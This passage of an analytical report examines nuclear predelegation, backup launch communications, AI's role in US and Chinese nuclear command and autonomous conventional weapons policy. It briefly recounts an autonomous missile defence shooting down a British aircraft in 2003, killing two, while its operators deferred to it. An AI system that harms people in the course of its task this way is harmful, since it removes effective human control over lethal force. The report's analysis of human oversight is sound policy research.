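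These questions resemble the checks that Perimeter's equipment would make: whether nuclear weapons have exploded on home soil and whether anyone in charge is still answering. But an American general could find that both conditions held and still keep his forces on the ground, because the declassified passages permit retaliation without requiring it.

The instructions covered more than retaliation for the destruction of Washington. Burr points out that, apart from a reference to missiles, they did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on major American forces overseas. If the Warsaw Pact had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

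This comes closer to a commitment device than anything else in the American record, because Eisenhower had replaced a reluctant decision-maker with a more willing one for the threat that most needed support. De Gaulle's doubt was about a president far from the fighting. A general in Germany whose army was collapsing might have been much readier to fire, and the Soviet Union could have foreseen that, just as it could foresee a president's hesitation.

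But he kept the arrangement secret. Only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that the text would leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. So the allies who stood to gain from a more believable threat were also likely to object to it. The instructions' existence became public only in the early 1980s, and their main text only in 2001.

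Eisenhower also worked to keep the authority narrow, which suggests that he was not trying to make a threat more frightening. He tightened the wording of successive drafts so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He said delegating it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". Burr suggests that Eisenhower could tolerate the remaining risk because he did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction.

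### Kennedy, Johnson and after

John F. Kennedy left the instructions in place through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His aide McGeorge Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, told colleagues in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide whether to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's instructions, and Johnson signed one that was "basically the same". McNamara's 1963 objection applies even more strongly to a machine, since a commander can at least telephone a colleague or question why only one bomb has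 gone off.

Schelling interpreted that year's campaign proposals to delegate nuclear authority as partly an attempt to look bolder to the enemy. By then, President Johnson had already delegated some of that authority. He could have made the threat more believable by announcing this, but he didn't.

The later history remains classified. The National Security Archive cites Blair's research as evidence that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. When the first documents came out in 1998, the Clinton White House refused to comment, but other sources said that some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. In 2001 a Pentagon representative apparently opposed releasing the full text because parts of it related to war plans then in effect. Some of the wording may therefore have survived the Cold War, but it may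 have covered only targets or procedures, not commanders' authority to fire.

### Getting the order through

A launch order has no effect unless it reaches the forces. The Air Force had command posts on the ground and in aircraft so that officers could still issue orders if an attack destroyed fixed headquarters. It also wanted a backup in case it lost both. In September 1961 Strategic Air Command asked for a radio link that would survive an attack and connect command posts to launch centres, according to FAS's *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)*.

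The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* describes how engineers replaced the nuclear warhead on some Minuteman missiles with two powerful radio transmitters. The Air Force would fire one of these missiles on a very high path, and its transmitters would broadcast the launch order to every bomber and missile crew within line of sight for up to 30 minutes. According to Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2025), the process started when the Air Force received a valid launch order.

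An interim version on smaller rockets went into service in Nebraska in 1963. The Minuteman version followed in Missouri in 1967. The museum counts six missiles, while Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System* lists ten. The Air Force shut the system down in 1991. By then, secure satellites could do the same job.

The system was less automatic than its recorded broadcast can make it sound. The recording saved the time needed to compose a message, but somebody still had to decide to send it. None of these accounts mentions a sensor that could launch the rocket.

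The Soviet command rockets also broadcast for about 30 minutes, so the two systems had much of their hardware in common. They differed most in what happened when the signal arrived. The Soviet signal would launch missiles without any action by their crews, while the American one went to bomber crews and launch officers who still had to carry out the order, so an American attack would have depended on many people.

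The rocket system existed to deliver the president's orders. The War Zone's *America's Cold War Doomsday Satellite* says that only the president can approve the use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance, but when the first rockets entered service, Eisenhower's instructions still allowed some commanders to do so on their own authority. Such a commander may also have been able to send his order by rocket.

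Some invented figures show how far people and radios can go towards assured retaliation without an automatic trigger. Suppose that only the president can order a launch, that he has a 50% chance of surviving an attack, and that his order has a 40% chance of getting through. The chance that a launch order reaches the forces is 50% × 40%, or 20%. Now add three commanders with authority of their own, each with a 60% chance of surviving, and a rocket that raises the chance of getting through to 90%. The chance that at least one of the four can give the order is

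1 − (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 96.8%

and the chance that an order reaches the forces rises to about 87%. The calculation assumes that the four survive or die independently, which is generous, since an attacker who knew about the commanders would aim at all of them. It also says nothing about whether any of them would want to fire.

Knowing about the rockets could have helped to deter the Soviets from attacking, because cutting the ground links would not have stopped the Americans from sending a launch order. But the Soviets could still have doubted whether the Americans would give the order. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Washington presented the rockets to Moscow as a threat to retaliate automatically.

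### Artificial intelligence in American nuclear command

Much of the equipment American forces use for nuclear command is old. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the networks used floppy disks until 2019, and staff officers in military operations centres may still type in information by hand or read it out over secure telephones. The article covers a debate on whether to bring artificial intelligence into these networks. Neither side wanted a computer to decide on a launch.

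Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, surveyed publications from governments, technical journals and industry. She found American work on using artificial intelligence for many supporting tasks, such as checking communication equipment for faults, planning the maintenance of B-52 bombers, and managing the warhead stockpile. For some systems, she writes that the Americans "may" be using artificial intelligence, because the public documents don't show whether they are.

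General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, testified in March 2025 that his command would use artificial intelligence "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of bridging the gap towards adopting it in nuclear systems, which suggests that much of the work remained. He said the technology would remain subordinate to human authority and repeated the Pentagon's 2022 promise word for word. The promise was therefore still in place at least two months after the change of president, although Cotton had already held the post under Biden.

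Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject in the Biden administration, draws the same boundary. He told ChinaTalk that artificial intelligence "has to be throughout" nuclear command because it will greatly help early warning and detection, but that the decision to launch must stay with the president. When he proposed in 2021 that the United States rule out machine decisions on nuclear use, Pentagon officials thought the idea weird and asked why anyone would do such a thing. They gave no sign of planning an automatic launch system to frighten Moscow or Beijing.

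The best-known proposal for such a system came from outside the government. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that a president could choose responses in advance and leave artificial intelligence to detect an attack, pick a response and direct it. They offered this as one of four ways to cope with shrinking warning time and did not insist on it. The next month, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, told a conference that he had read the article and his immediate answer was "No. We do not", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). Within four weeks of the proposal, the website that published it also ran a rebuttal, O’Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019).

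In the same speech, Shanahan described himself as the department's strongest supporter of artificial intelligence. He made an exception for nuclear command because he considered the decision the ultimate human one and thought the technology was immature. Better technology could weaken the second reason but not the first.

### China's stored warheads and new silos

For decades China kept most of its warheads in storage, apart from the missiles, and relied on hiding enough of both to survive a surprise attack and retaliate later. A leader with such a force doesn't have to decide within minutes, because the weapons can't be fired that quickly. A false alarm is also less dangerous, since soldiers would have to fetch the warheads and fit them to the missiles before anyone could launch by mistake.

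Most Chinese warheads still seem to be in storage. Independent researchers estimate that China had about 620 at the start of 2026, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. The same article reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts only about 34 Chinese warheads, or about one in twenty, as deployed, meaning on missiles or at bomber bases. The United States has deployed roughly 1,800 of its 3,700. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of about 600 for China, with more in production.

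In 2021 independent analysts found three new missile fields in China with room for up to 320 silos. The Pentagon judges in its latest annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), that China has probably put missiles in more than 100 of these silos. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon considers the missiles "very likely intended to support" what it calls early warning counterstrike.

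Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon's term means something similar to launch on warning. His team at the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear forces, has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm the figure of 100 loaded silos, but he allows that the Pentagon may have evidence from spies or intercepted messages.

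The two sets of numbers are hard to reconcile. If more than 100 silos hold missiles ready to fire on warning, China should have at least 100 deployed warheads, about three times the Stockholm institute's estimate. The institute may be counting too few warheads, the Pentagon may be counting too many silos, or the missiles may be in their silos without warheads. In the last case, China would have built much of the machinery for launch on warning while keeping its older practice of storing warheads separately. That practice makes launch on warning impossible, because crews cannot fetch and fit a warhead before an incoming missile arrives.

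Outsiders also disagree about why China is building up its arsenal. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that number, China would have to add warheads several times faster than it did in 2025, when the Stockholm institute estimates it added about 20. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on Chinese sources to argue that China's leaders have always shaped the force around whichever country they judged to be the main adversary, so growth need not mean a new strategy. On this reading, China is trying to secure its ability to retaliate against the United States.

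If China wanted to make threats that an adversary would more readily doubt, such as limited nuclear use in a regional war, it might try to make them believable with smaller weapons. The Pentagon had already judged that China was probably seeking low-yield warheads for small nuclear conflicts, and its latest report estimates their yield at below 10 kilotons. These warheads would give Chinese leaders an option that an adversary might believe they would use. This approach resembles the American preference for adding options, and it leaves the decision with the leaders.

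### How launch on warning would work

Korda relays the Pentagon's account of China's early-warning sequence. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of its launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars then probably confirm the alert and add detail. The warning gives a "command authority" a chance to launch before the incoming warheads explode. Korda notes that the American and Russian systems also require confirmation from two kinds of sensor.

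Lowther and McGiffin give typical flight times of about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 15 for one fired from a submarine. With an alert after four minutes, China would have 26 minutes left in the first case and 11 in the second. Some of that time would go to using its radars, reaching the leaders, sending the order to the missiles and launching them. If these steps took eight minutes in total, the leaders would have 18 minutes to decide if the incoming missile was land-based and three if it came from a submarine. The eight minutes are a guess, and China has not published a figure.

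In a December 2024 exercise, Chinese forces fired several long-range missiles in quick succession. The Pentagon took this as evidence that China could rapidly launch many missiles from silos, according to The Washington Times (2025). It expects Chinese forces to keep refining and training for such an operation for the rest of the decade.

Saalman cites a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, which found that Chinese nuclear orders would most likely pass straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the commanders who run conventional campaigns. Command posts underground, on trucks and in aircraft would back up the main centre in Beijing. This route is fast and keeps generals from acting on their own, but it depends heavily on the commission's survival.

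China has not said who would give the order if the commission's members were dead. The backup posts could have their own authority to launch, as Eisenhower's commanders did, or they could only pass on orders. China's leaders have removed dozens of senior officers in corruption investigations, according to the Pentagon, and may be slow to give others nuclear authority. They might in theory prefer a machine, but they would still have to trust the officers and contractors who built it, and investigators have already found silos with lids that didn't work properly.

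Chinese leaders may also struggle to decide quickly. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has argued that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. She was writing about crisis telephone lines, and a government may answer a missile faster than a diplomatic call. But if she is right, launch on warning would require Chinese leaders to break a habit of deciding slowly. China could adapt by settling its responses in advance, which would leave its leaders less to decide when a warning comes.

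The United States made a similar change. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a Strategic Air Command history of 1968 suggested that launch on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles, and the option became part of official war planning under Carter and Reagan. The American case shows that a state can keep this option for decades without handing the launch decision to a machine.

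Launch on warning improves the chance that a country can fire its missiles before they are destroyed, but it doesn't make leaders more willing to fire them. It also applies only to an attack on the homeland, when most adversaries already expect retaliation. It would not make a Chinese threat over Taiwan more credible.

### What Chinese researchers write about artificial intelligence

The Chinese government says little about how it would use artificial intelligence in nuclear command, so outsiders rely on academic and military journals. Saalman found both optimists and pessimists in these journals. A researcher at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that artificial intelligence could make early warning more reliable and so reduce the risk of misjudgement. Others worried that nobody would be able to explain in an emergency why an opaque system had reached its conclusion.

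A 2018 report from Tsinghua University sets out the main fear. It argues that artificial intelligence could help the United States find and track mobile missile launchers. Even if the technology missed some launchers, it could weaken the credibility of nuclear retaliation. Leaders who felt exposed would then come under pressure to strike first.

This fear is about China's ability to retaliate. The authors did not suggest that Americans doubted China's will to avenge a nuclear attack. In Saalman's account, they proposed stronger silos, attacks on the enemy's sensors, deception, and data designed to fool the enemy's software, but not an automatic launch system. They also warned that an arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe systems.

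The concern has grown. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarises a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies that the *New York Times* published in November 2026. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that artificial intelligence and other technologies could cut the American decision process from the usual 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a Chinese forecast, and no American official makes a similar claim in the statements covered here.

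American officials and the two Chinese researchers may be considering different effects of the same technology. If software cuts the analysis of a warning from five minutes to one, the president gains four minutes to think. But the United States could also use those four minutes to launch its own attack sooner, and a Chinese planner has to allow for that. Chinese leaders could then feel that they need faster warning and decisions too, even if neither side had delegated anything to a machine.

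Saalman also lists Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and bombers that appear to use artificial intelligence to follow events and support decisions. Her evidence comes partly from technical, media and industry reports, which are better evidence that equipment exists than of who relies on it. She ranks China a "distant second" to the United States in official openness on the subject.

### When a human decision becomes a formality

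The United States and China have been exploring artificial intelligence in the parts of nuclear command that their 2024 pledge leaves out, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the *New York Times* that, in his view, nobody is handing launch decisions to artificial intelligence, but from now on it will shape everything that informs leaders' decisions about whether to fire.

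The value of a human decision as a safeguard depends on how often the person would reject a wrong recommendation. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. Leaders with 20 minutes to question it might reject 95% of such alarms, which would mean one mistaken launch every 200 years on average. If they had three minutes and rejected only half, there would be one every 20 years. If they always accepted the alarm, there would be one every ten years, the same as if a machine made the decision.

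Better software could also reduce the risk of a mistaken war. If it produced a convincing false alarm only once in 100 years, leaders who rejected half of them would start a war by mistake once in 200 years, the same as the careful leaders with the worse system. This is the serious case for using artificial intelligence in early warning. But people may trust a system more as it improves, and no country has enough real nuclear attacks on record to test one. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using artificial intelligence across the command network may give leaders false confidence in the information they see.

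Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants the American and Chinese governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same term to justify different amounts of automation. He also proposed an explicit ban on letting artificial intelligence decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has endorsed his proposals. A shared definition might include a minimum time for a leader to decide, or a requirement that an adviser see the raw sensor data, but each side would then have to reveal how little time its current arrangements allow.

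If leaders came to approve a launch after every warning, an adversary would have less reason to hope they would hesitate. A state could thus gradually move towards automatic retaliation without deciding to.

### The American and Chinese systems against the four tests

| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A machine decides to use force | No. The president decides, and from the late 1950s some commanders could decide in an emergency | No sign of it. The Central Military Commission decides, possibly within minutes |
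| The state built the system to change an adversary's beliefs | Mostly no. The aim was to retaliate after losing the president or the communication links | Mostly no. The aim appears to be to save missiles from a first strike |
| The adversary knows what would set it off | No. Eisenhower's instructions stayed secret for more than two decades | Partly. China shows off missiles and mentions early warning, but publishes no rule for firing |
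| The arrangement is hard to reverse | No. A president could withdraw the authority, and it lapsed once contact returned | No. Leaders can decline to fire on a warning |

China's entry on the third test rests partly on an arms control white paper of November 2025. In a passage quoted by Saalman, China says it is building capabilities in "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" to deter nuclear attack. Two months earlier, China had paraded what was probably a silo-based missile. It evidently wants adversaries to know that its forces are becoming quicker, but neither the passage nor the parade suggests that a machine would act if the leaders hesitated.

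The judgements on the first test are the least secure. Outsiders have not seen the software in either country's warning network, the current American rules for when the president is dead or unreachable, or any Chinese equivalent. Either country could have a classified system designed to guarantee retaliation. Eisenhower's instructions are a reason to take that possibility seriously, because they governed the use of nuclear weapons for more than twenty years before the public learned of them.

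## Why armed forces buy autonomous conventional weapons

As far as outsiders can tell, a person still gives the launch order in the American, Russian and Chinese nuclear forces. Conventional forces have automated more. A warship's defensive gun can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for the crew, and some drones can pick out a target and attack it after losing contact with their operators. These weapons meet the first of the four tests for an automated commitment device, that a machine decides to use force. The remaining question is whether any of the three states bought them in order to be unable to back down.

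Officials usually explain the purchases by speed, numbers or cost. The commitment argument comes almost entirely from scholars.

### How a conventional weapon could bind a government

Michael Horowitz, who later ran the experiments on automated nuclear threats with Schwartz, examined autonomous weapons and deterrence in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which summarises his talk, he focused on how these weapons may act faster than people and may leave people with less control over battlefield choices. That loss of control would make a commitment possible.

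Suppose a government wants to protect an island partner from invasion. It places anti-ship missiles and armed drones along the likely crossing route, programs them to attack any warship that passes a published line, and gives up its ability to recall them. The attacker can no longer hope that the government will back down before the first shots. Once the weapons sink several ships, the attacker will probably strike the government's bases, and the government will be at war whether or not it would have chosen to fight. The American garrison in Berlin had a similar effect, except that the deaths of its soldiers would have started the wider war.

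A conventional device of this kind is less frightening than a doomsday machine, so a government might be willing to build it. Firing it by mistake would kill sailors but would not destroy cities. It also commits the government less firmly, because the missiles run out and the government can still apologise, negotiate or abandon its partner after the first battle.

The owner would also struggle to prove that the weapons were out of its control. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security article, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The drones can find and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. An army with these drones could drop that rule without changing anything an enemy could see. An enemy who is told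 that the drones now act alone therefore has good reason to suspect a bluff.

Naval mines avoid part of this problem, because everyone knows that a mine explodes without anyone's approval. A minefield that its owner cannot quickly clear is probably the closest thing in common use to an automatic conventional commitment. But navies mostly lay mines to block or delay ships, and they did so long before anyone theorised about commitment.

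*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a theory paper, develops a different version of the idea, in which a government sets up an algorithm that estimates how much the state values whatever is in dispute and then takes a costly action in proportion. The algorithm might issue warnings that require forces to prepare, or even use up ammunition and equipment without hurting anyone. The adversary could infer from the expense how much the state cared, and the algorithm would stop leaders from deciding afterwards to save the money. Such a system would signal a willingness to fight without starting a fight. The paper relies on Schwartz and Horowitz's work on nuclear weapons for evidence that people see automated systems as commitments, so the conventional version is still mostly theory.

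Uncrewed weapons can also weaken a commitment. If a state replaces a garrison like the one in Berlin with drones, an attacker can destroy them all without killing anyone, and the state may find it easier not to respond.

### Ships and bases that defend themselves

The United States has used weapons with automatic modes for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles and aircraft. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second reaches its target in about 83 seconds. If ten arrive together, the crew has about eight seconds for each, and less if the missiles are faster.

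That is the official reason too. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. It exempts weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and occupied bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment, not people. A saturation attack involves more missiles or aircraft than the defenders can handle at once.

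Human supervision can have very little effect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The system was in autonomous mode, and its operators had one minute to overrule it but trusted it instead. An adversary might therefore expect a supervised weapon to behave much like an automatic one. But these defences add little to a threat, since they are meant to fire only at things that are already attacking.

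### The directive and its pending revision

The Pentagon's rules for conventional weapons are looser than its promise on nuclear weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard the Pentagon kept in 2023. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

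The directive allows weapons that choose their own targets but leaves very little room for one that its owner cannot stop. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask for more instructions. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive repeats, add that people must be able to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. A designer who wanted to build a weapon that a president could not call off would have to break or evade most of these rules.

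According to CSIS, Horowitz was the Pentagon official in charge of the directive's 2023 revision, so he knew the academic argument that its rules conflict with. However, the directive is mainly about preventing failures, and an official who wanted to threaten Beijing would be unlikely to use it for that purpose.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive again and told it to review the text every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Trump said he wanted to keep the United States technically ahead of its rivals, remove bureaucracy that had slowed adoption, and respond to competitors who were deploying autonomous technology with little human oversight.

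The memorandum requires military artificial intelligence (AI) to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable a system on which American forces depend. The second rule followed a dispute in February between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over, among other things, the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier able to disable a system could undo a commitment, much as the third party to Schelling's bet could release the house buyer. But the White House said the rule was meant to keep systems available in combat, and the government can still disable them itself.

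American targeting doctrine has moved closer to full autonomy. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes future systems in which artificial intelligence initiates actions while people monitor them. According to the document, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

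The doctrine and the official's account may both be accurate, because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present. The reason given for removing people is that they are slow, not that they might lose their nerve. The Pentagon had also published earlier editions of the doctrine but kept this one off the internet. Publishing it would have made more sense if the aim were to frighten an adversary with machines that could not be called off.

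### Buying in bulk

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme faced immense technological and staffing problems.

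The second Trump administration has expanded and reorganised the effort. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that a single manager oversee offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply such systems for all the services. By then drones had caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Hegseth said that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread precise, low-cost strike weapons, and that the United States needed "both quality and quantity".

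The leaders of the project to create the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command wrote in a memo of 30 November that the command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In a hypothetical case, a $50,000 drone that makes an enemy fire a $1 million interceptor costs the enemy $950,000 more than it costs the drone's owner. The project is named after the battle of Agincourt, where English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in heavy armour. The command is due to start work by October 2027.

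The US Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and missile units, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The plan is meant to get equipment to soldiers faster, though these systems could be part of an automatic tripwire if someone programmed them that way.

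Horowitz himself gave much the same reasons when he explained why leaders of nuclear-capable countries want military AI. NTI's *Risky Business*, a summary of his remarks, lists speed, precision, bandwidth and decision-making, but not commitment.

### Being able to win and being unable to stop

If the United States automated conventional weapons anywhere to make its threats credible, that motive should appear in its plans for Taiwan. Washington is deliberately vague about whether it would fight for the island, and Beijing has reason to doubt that it would. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the new commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed craft if China invaded. He called it an "unmanned hellscape" and said it would delay the invasion for about a month while other forces arrived.

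Paparo was describing what strategists call deterrence by denial, in which the attacker holds back because it expects to fail. He claimed that the invasion would go badly, not that the drones would attack regardless of what the president wanted. A commitment device addresses the attacker's doubt about whether the defender will fight at all.

A small calculation separates the two. Suppose that an invader gains 10 if it takes the island and loses 20 if it tries and fails. Let *d* be the chance that the defender fights, and *f* the chance that the invasion fails if it does. The invasion is then worth

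10 × (1 − *d* × *f*) − 20 × *d* × *f* = 10 − 30 × *d* × *f*

to the invader. If *d* is 50% and *f* is 40%, the invasion is worth +4 and goes ahead. Better weapons that raise *f* to 80% lower the value to −2. A commitment device that raises *d* to 90% lowers it to −0.8 without improving the weapons at all. Either would deter, but each has a limit. If the defender is certain to fight but has only a 30% chance of defeating the invasion, attacking is still worth +1. The same is true if the defender is certain to win but has only a 30% chance of fighting. An admiral who worries mainly about *f* will ask for drones, and he will get little from a machine that forces a president to fight with too few of them.

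The hellscape plan may also raise *d*. A president who can send drones first risks fewer American lives by carrying out a threat, and China could take that into account. This would make the threat more credible while leaving the president free not to carry it out. Risking fewer lives also works against the tripwire effect, though, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump ordered in January 2025, raises the same issue for the American homeland. The plan includes interceptors in space that would destroy missiles soon after launch. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so machines would probably have to make much of the decision to fire. The shield might therefore pass the first test more clearly than any other American project. But its official purpose is to stop missiles from reaching American territory.

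A missile shield that worked well could still make American promises to allies easier to believe. A president who thought New York was safe would have less to lose by defending Paris. But the shield would also give Russia and China reason to worry about whether they could retaliate, the same fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

### Russia and jammed drones

In February 2025 Russia began using the V2U, a small attack drone that waits over an area and dives on a target. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can apparently find, choose and attack a target without an operator. Its sensors and software let it keep working where the enemy blocks radio control.

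This description comes from Russia's enemy and covers only what the drone can do, so Moscow's reasons have to be inferred. The obvious one is that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Ukraine has responded to jamming in similar ways. In its June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final groups of targets, but the drones could adjust their flight and complete the attack after losing the signal.

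A drone without a radio link is hard to reverse in the narrow sense that, like a bullet, it cannot be recalled. But the soldier who launches it has already decided to attack, and the adversary learns of the commitment only when the drone arrives, too late to give way.

### China and weapons that nobody can stop

Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentized", meaning that armed forces will use artificial intelligence throughout their planning, command and weapons, as they earlier came to use computer networks. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. The stated reason for investing is to keep up with this change. Sacks (2023) likewise writes in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, an article in an American military journal, that both China and the United States are investing heavily to gain a military advantage.

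A drone swarm can attack from many directions and use up a defender's ammunition, and it needs few operators. These benefits remain even if the commander can call the swarm back.

In a working paper for United Nations talks in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable kinds. Under China's definition, a weapon is unacceptable only if it meets all five conditions: it is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect.

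Critics have long complained that hardly any real weapon would meet all five conditions, so China could support a ban and still build almost anything it wanted. That is a fair objection if the definition is meant to limit arms. The third condition, that nobody can stop the weapon, matters most for commitment, because a commitment device has to be impossible to stop. China could build such a weapon without meeting its own definition if the weapon was accurate and did not learn. But this would be an odd choice for a government that has told other states that the inability to stop a weapon is part of what makes it unacceptable.

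### The reasons side by side

| System | Official or apparent reason | Any sign of a commitment motive |
|---|---|---|
| American ship and base defences | Attacks arrive too fast or in too great numbers for people | None; operators supervise and can switch them off |
| Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command | Numbers, low cost and faster adoption | None |
| "Hellscape" in the Taiwan Strait | Delay an invasion until other forces arrive | Meant to deter, but by making the invasion fail |
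| Golden Dome | Stop missiles before they reach the United States | None stated; could make risks for allies easier to accept |
| Russia's V2U drone | Keep working under jamming (inferred) | None; a person launches it |
| Chinese swarms and "intelligentized" forces | Keep up with changes in warfare | None; China calls some unstoppable weapons unacceptable |

### What officials may leave out

Officials tailor the reasons they give to their audience. The Pentagon emphasizes cost when it explains drones to Congress and survival when it explains them to soldiers. Neither audience would welcome a plan to start a war without a president's consent. If such a plan existed, Washington could tell Beijing about it privately and keep it out of all budget documents. Trump's June memorandum has a classified annex, and Paparo said that his plan for the strait involved classified capabilities.

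Official rules may also describe the weapons the Pentagon wants rather than the ones it has. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, asked officials on ten military AI projects about the department's guidelines for responsible use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. A required off-switch may therefore be missing or faulty. But if careless engineering leaves the owner unable to stop a weapon, that doesn't deter adversaries, because they don't know about the fault.

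How a state designs, places and tests its weapons is better evidence of its motives than its officials' speeches. A state that wanted to commit itself to carrying out a threat would leave out the recall link even where jamming was not a problem, place the weapons where an attacker could not avoid them, and let the adversary watch a test. The Pentagon instead requires controls for switching weapons off, and Anduril reportedly still requires an operator's approval in a drone that could work without it.

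A government's motives can also change after it buys the weapons. If it bought 10,000 drones because they were cheap, in a crisis it could load software that makes them attack any ship crossing a given line. It could then announce that it had destroyed the recall codes, though the adversary might not believe it.

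## Experiments and war games on automated threats

There is no clear case of a state building a machine to back a doubtful nuclear threat and then telling its adversary about it. The evidence on whether such a threat would work comes from surveys and war games about imaginary crises. In *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British legislators and members of the public how they would respond if Russia said that a computer would carry out its nuclear threat.

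The experiments measured both credibility, meaning whether people think Russia would use the weapons, and effectiveness, meaning whether they would give in. Automation affected the public's responses on one measure and the legislators' on the other, so the results are harder to interpret than the headline finding that automation strengthens a threat implies.

### A threat against NATO in 2030

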